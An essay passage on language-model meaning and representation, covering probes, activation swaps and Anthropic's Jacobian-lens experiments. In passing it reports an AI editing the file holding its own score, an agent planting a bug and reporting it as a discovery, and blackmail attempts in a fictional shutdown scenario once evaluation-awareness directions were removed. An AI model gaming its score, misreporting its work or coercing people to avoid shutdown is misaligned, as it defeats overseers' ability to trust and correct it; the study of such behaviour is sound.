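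For any sequence of tokens, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is very close to MacKay's table of acts and circumstances. His imaginary typewriter with 5,000 keys worked the same way. By his definition, a sentence in the prompt has a received meaning for the model because it selects one state of readiness from a great many. But every act in the model's table is an act of writing, whereas Ava could also go and look for Napoleon's tomb.

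The model can still be wrong about text. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, suggest a test for whether such a mistake is a misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes "is", and researchers have already found the activity that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. If that activity is in its "singular" state, they shift it to "plural" and leave everything else alone. If the verb then changes to "are", that is good evidence that the model had the subject's number wrong and that this caused the mistake. The test requires a standard of correctness, which pretraining plausibly provides, because tracking the subject's number reduced prediction error during training.

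A network trained on text can sometimes learn to track what the text describes as well as its wording. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found that its activations encoded the position of the pieces, and when they altered the encoded position, the predicted moves changed to match. Othello is a special case because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no amount of text about buses determines when tonight's bus will leave.

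Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer, from the fact that training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, that the model only predicts tokens. They are right about abilities, since a model may learn arithmetic because arithmetic helps it predict. Aboutness is a harder case because, on the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea, what training rewarded partly determines what a state is about, and these models were rewarded for matching text.

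### The same model after feedback

Most people never use a model in this raw form. After pretraining, engineers train it further, first on examples of good responses and then on judgments of responses. People may make these judgments by choosing the better of two answers. For programming tasks, a computer can make them automatically by running the code and checking the output.

When a model is trained on feedback, people compare its answers and their verdicts change its weights, so the norm is a good verdict. If those people check a bus timetable, a wrong departure time lowers the score, and the states that help the model get the time right exist partly because of when buses leave. Feedback also changes what the model is ready to do. A pretrained model may follow a question with three more questions, as a quiz would, whereas a model trained on feedback is ready to answer it.

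Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière rely on this difference in "The Vector Grounding Problem". They ask Harnad's question about networks that compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols. "Grounding" has several meanings, including having senses and a body, but they argue that the only one that matters here is a connection between an internal state and what it refers to. The state must be causally linked to the thing and have the function of carrying information about it. The causal link can run through text, because people wrote much of it in response to how things were. As Millière and Buckner report the argument, the function can come from feedback, which selects some internal states for the information they carry about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining alone may give states this function in limited domains, and that cameras and bodies are neither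 necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

The argument has some force, but it depends on what the judges' verdicts track. A tired judge who can't check the timetable may prefer whichever answer sounds more confident. Training would then favour states that track what judges like, just as the trainer who miscounted gave the rover a setting that matched his labels. Automatic checks do better when a wrong answer is unlikely to pass them.

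In use, this model can be wrong about the bus without the error having any effect on it. Its weights stay the same when the user finds the stop empty. If she types "it left at nine", her message becomes part of the conversation and changes the answers that follow. The model therefore gets feedback only when a person reports what happened.

### An agent that sees the results

An agent gets such reports without waiting for a person. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing test pass. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text. The model tries to open a settings file in one folder and gets the error "no such file". It searches, finds the file in another folder, and uses the new location for the rest of the job.

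The weights haven't changed, but the activations have, because the model computes them from a record that now includes the failure. In this respect the agent is like the hand-set rover with a supervisor, which could correct K but not the rule behind K. If the agent tends to guess where files are, it will still do so in later tasks.

Shepherds bred collies to have certain goals, so the fact that a programmer chose an agent's goal does not by itself show that the goal isn't the agent's own. A more serious worry is that the agent can often access and alter its standard of success. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, was given the task of improving a system's performance score and edited the file that held the score. A rover that could change the reading on its own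 charge meter would have the same problem, but its battery would still run down.

| | Text predictor | After feedback | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | text, prediction, weights, during training only | answer, verdict, weights, and later the user's replies | command, result, next command |
| Norm | match the next token | get a good verdict | finish the task, judged by the results that come back |
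| Readiness | to continue any text | to answer, explain or refuse | to act, check, and try another way |
| Possible error | about the text | about the world, where the verdicts depended on it | about the world, and open to correction in the same run |

### What a probe can show

The table describes what happens outside the network. To find out whether anything inside the agent is about the settings file, researchers have to examine the activations, usually starting with a probe. They record the activations in many situations, label each recording with the feature of interest, and train a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier does well on new recordings, the activations carry information about the feature.

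Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties that people often conflate when they call such a state a representation: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a format that later stages could easily read, and later stages actually use it. The signals leaving the eye, for example, contain useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them extensively before it can act on that information. A successful probe shows that a state carries information. A successful linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, also gives some evidence that the format is usable. Neither result shows that later stages use the information.

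A probe is an external interpreter, a classifier that assigns labels the researcher chose. In the rover, a probe could decode the lamp's colour perfectly from the memory cell that the engineer connected to nothing else. A second probe could read the counter K as the distance to the lamp, and a third could read it just as accurately as the distance to the clock above the lamp. None of these results would show what the rover does with the cell or the counter.

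Changing a state inside a system can show whether the system uses it. If an engineer changes K from 2 to 3 and the rover advances three times, the rover uses K. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Lasri and colleagues, who erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations and found that it got worse at making verbs agree. But the rover test doesn't settle whether K means "lamp" or "clock", because both readings predict three advances. What a state is about also depends on what counts as success and on what the system would do if things went wrong.

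Baker and colleagues do not think stricter uses of the word "representation" are always better. But a state that researchers can decode with a probe and the model itself never uses has no more intrinsic intentionality than ink on a page, which has meaning only because people interpret it.

### A decoded map in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download. The model had to move a marker through a square grid to a goal by answering up, down, left or right. At each step it received the whole grid as text, including the walls. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from open floors to mazes, and the model attempted each one ten times.

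On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest and 66.6 per cent in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. When Arghal and colleagues left a key in a grid that had no door, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect an association from the training text, since keys in games usually have a use. If so, a tendency learned in pretraining was interfering with the model's pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

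To find the map, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and trained probes to predict what was in each square. In 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1 per cent of the squares correctly, and a probe with an extra layer identified 75.7 per cent. The decoded maps marked several squares around the true goal as the goal and left out many walls, but even on the largest grids, the best guess for the position of the marker or the goal was off by less than two steps on average. After the model had reasoned about its move, accuracy in decoding the map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while accuracy in decoding the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent.

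Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 82.5 per cent of the moves made sense on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one. We would expect this if the model sometimes had a false map and acted sensibly on it, much as the rover advances the wrong distance when K is wrong.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look. On an open grid with the goal in a random place, a step upwards is correct about half the time, because the goal is above the marker about half the time. The 57.9 per cent therefore needs comparing with the score of a random map, which could plausibly be about half. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did in almost every condition. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real one (86.6 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and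 61.1 per cent on the largest). The researchers attribute this to having reduced a blurred map to a single best guess. Allowing several candidate positions raised the agreement, but it would do so to some extent even for a bad map, because more moves then count as correct.

They also intervened on the model by copying activations between runs on two 7 by 7 grids. The grids in each pair differed in the position of the marker or the goal, so that no move was right for both. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did change it, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. But copying every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to giving it the other answer.

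The experiment shows that a probe can recover a rough map from the model, but not whether the model uses it to choose its moves. The information might be spread over several layers, as Arghal and colleagues think, in which case changing one layer would have no effect. The experiment also didn't test whether the model retains information about what it can no longer see. The rover passed that test, because K kept its value when the lamp went out. This model saw the whole grid at every step, so it had no need to retain anything. The researchers tried hiding parts of the grid, but GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both kept retracing their steps, and the researchers left that version for later work.

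### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues had more success with interventions, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method doesn't start from a researcher's labels. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged the result over a thousand passages:

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer).

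The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J, and then by the matrix that the model uses to turn final activations into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. The lens also gives each word a direction in the space of activations, so researchers can swap two words in an activation. If an activation measures 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", they change these values to 1 and 5 and leave the rest as it was.

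One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that needed an unstated middle step. The swap produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the animal to reach the number, and that the effect did not come from the "spider" direction containing some "8".

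Another experiment is even closer to MacKay's account. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way whichever question followed, and the model gave China's capital, language or continent, as the prompt required. One state had changed what the model was ready to say in several circumstances, most of which would never arise in a given run. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the correct new answer rank first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

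Experiments with Spanish passages gave the clearest case of a state that people can read but the model doesn't use. The researchers set four tasks: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage changed language partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were much the same for all eight passages. A probe for "Spanish" would have succeeded in every task, even though two of the tasks didn't depend on the state it found.

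A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. Given text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its own lines in about the right place, though no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines, so something in the network must have tracked the width all along in another form.

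These results support a fairly strong claim about what the model uses. They also suggest that a probe with access to the whole representation may rely on the wrong part of it. When the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens reads and the rest, the part the lens reads made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. When the task was to name something the model had thought of, swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

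Gurnee and colleagues compare the words in the lens with the contents of a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts planning where to shop with adjusting one's posture without noticing. The researchers take no position on whether the models feel anything. The comparison doesn't affect what the swaps show about use.

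Their training experiment bears directly on readiness, because changing what the model would say if interrupted also changed what it did without interruption. The researchers stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. One test gave the model a record in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead, and asked for a progress report. An automatic grader scored the reports from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. It rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25.

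In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant with access to a company's email, where it read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The scenario was invented, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for these words, it rarely described the scenario as a test, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The internal state seems to have been true of the model's situation, and removing it affected some decisions in the way we would expect from its content. It wasn't the main reason for the good behaviour, since the model still made no attempt at blackmail in the other 167 runs.

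These experiments don't settle whether the "spider" state is about spiders or about how people write about them. Swapping the state changes what the model writes about legs as well as the word, so it does more than store a word for later use. But its only effects in these experiments are on further text, and a state that tracked how people write about spiders would have the same effects. The lens also finds only concepts whose names are a single token, and some of its lists make no sense. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same models because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights, although the lens also works on open models.

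### What the words mean

Whether a model's words mean something is a separate question from whether its internal states do. "The last bus leaves at ten" means something in English whether it comes from a driver, a poster or a computer. Krzanowski's copier of hieroglyphs produced meaningful marks without any thoughts about what they meant.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words have any literal meaning. Their argument is short:

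1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
3. Therefore what they produce has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. A woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that it is the animal. It is actually a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, and they take her to be talking about that. Most people would judge that what Sita said is false, so her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant, even though her listeners understood something else. The same holds for pronouns and words like "tall", and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it holds for all language. Sounds and marks could have meant anything, conventions give them their meanings, and a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply.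 For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

These cases show that intentions determine which of a sentence's possible meanings applies. They are weaker evidence that a sentence has no meaning without such an intention. MacKay distinguishes intended, received and conventional meaning. Sita's intended meaning was the animal, and the received meaning was the equipment. Conventional meaning doesn't require the particular sender to intend anything. If a model has no intentions, its sentences have no intended meaning, but they may still have a conventional one, or several if they are ambiguous. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn truths from a model's output and that it seems meaningful to them. The simpler explanation of both facts is that the sentences have their usual English meanings.

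Jumbly Grindrod defends a view of this kind in "Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality" (2024). He argues that critics apply the wrong test when they ask whether a model meets the conditions for having mental states with content. Words depend on a language that already exists. According to theories designed for words, including Millikan's, a model's output can be meaningful even if nothing in the model is a thought. Grindrod therefore rejects the first premise and does not need to challenge the second.

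Keshet also avoids the conclusion, by holding that a language model's aboutness is derived. Keshet agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that the model supplies no meaning of its own, and adds that people supply it instead. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold a similar view, that a model's words inherit their meaning from the human text it learned from. They point out, however, that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for one of its parts. Nobody has used that name before, so the model can't have inherited its reference from earlier text. They reply that models may have intentions, if crediting them with intentions best explains what they do.

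That gives a reason to doubt the second premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by claiming that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to. This is too strong, because text varies with the world, though imperfectly, and so carries some information about it. Mollo and Millière reject the claim for another reason. They think feedback can give internal states the function of carrying such information. The claim also fits poorly with a model that has been given photographs of bats, or an agent that has just opened the file it mentions.

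Even if a model's states are about the world, the model may not have intentions. In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?", first circulated in 2024, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They conclude that the models have internal representations, on several leading theories. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence for these inconclusive. On their view the second premise remains open, and representation alone can't refute it.

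Researchers could test part of this. When an agent writes that a bat is stuck in a window, they could swap an internal state connected with animals for one connected with sport. If the agent then calls a glazier when it would otherwise have called a wildlife charity, the original state was doing some of what Sita's intention does. Gurnee and colleagues ran a simpler experiment of this kind. They asked a model to think of a sport, replaced its internal state for "soccer" with one for "rugby" before it answered, and it named rugby. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a real intention has to be about bats, and that the state in the bat example is not. But then their premise would depend on a claim about what internal states are about, which they would need to defend separately.

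A model's words and internal states can also differ in content within a single run. In one of the Anthropic tests, Opus 4.6 was supposed to find a bug in a program, failed, and planted one to present as a discovery. As it wrote about adding the bug, "fake" appeared in the lens before any similar word appeared in its text. A sentence claiming a discovery would describe the bug as discovered, because that is what the English words mean, and it would be false. The state, if the lens reads it correctly, accurately marked the bug as a fabrication. In this case the researchers only read the state and didn't alter it, so it is less certain that the state guided the deception.

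Some words an agent writes are also connected to things in a way that doesn't depend on English. When it writes a command to open "settings.txt", the computer uses that string to find a particular file, regardless of what "settings" means in English. This is designation in Newell and Simon's sense, and the file designated is outside the network. If the file has moved, the command fails, the agent looks elsewhere, and the next command contains a different path. To show that a state inside the network is about the file's location, researchers would have to find the state, change it without changing the text, and see whether the agent went to the wrong folder and then corrected itself when the file wasn't there.
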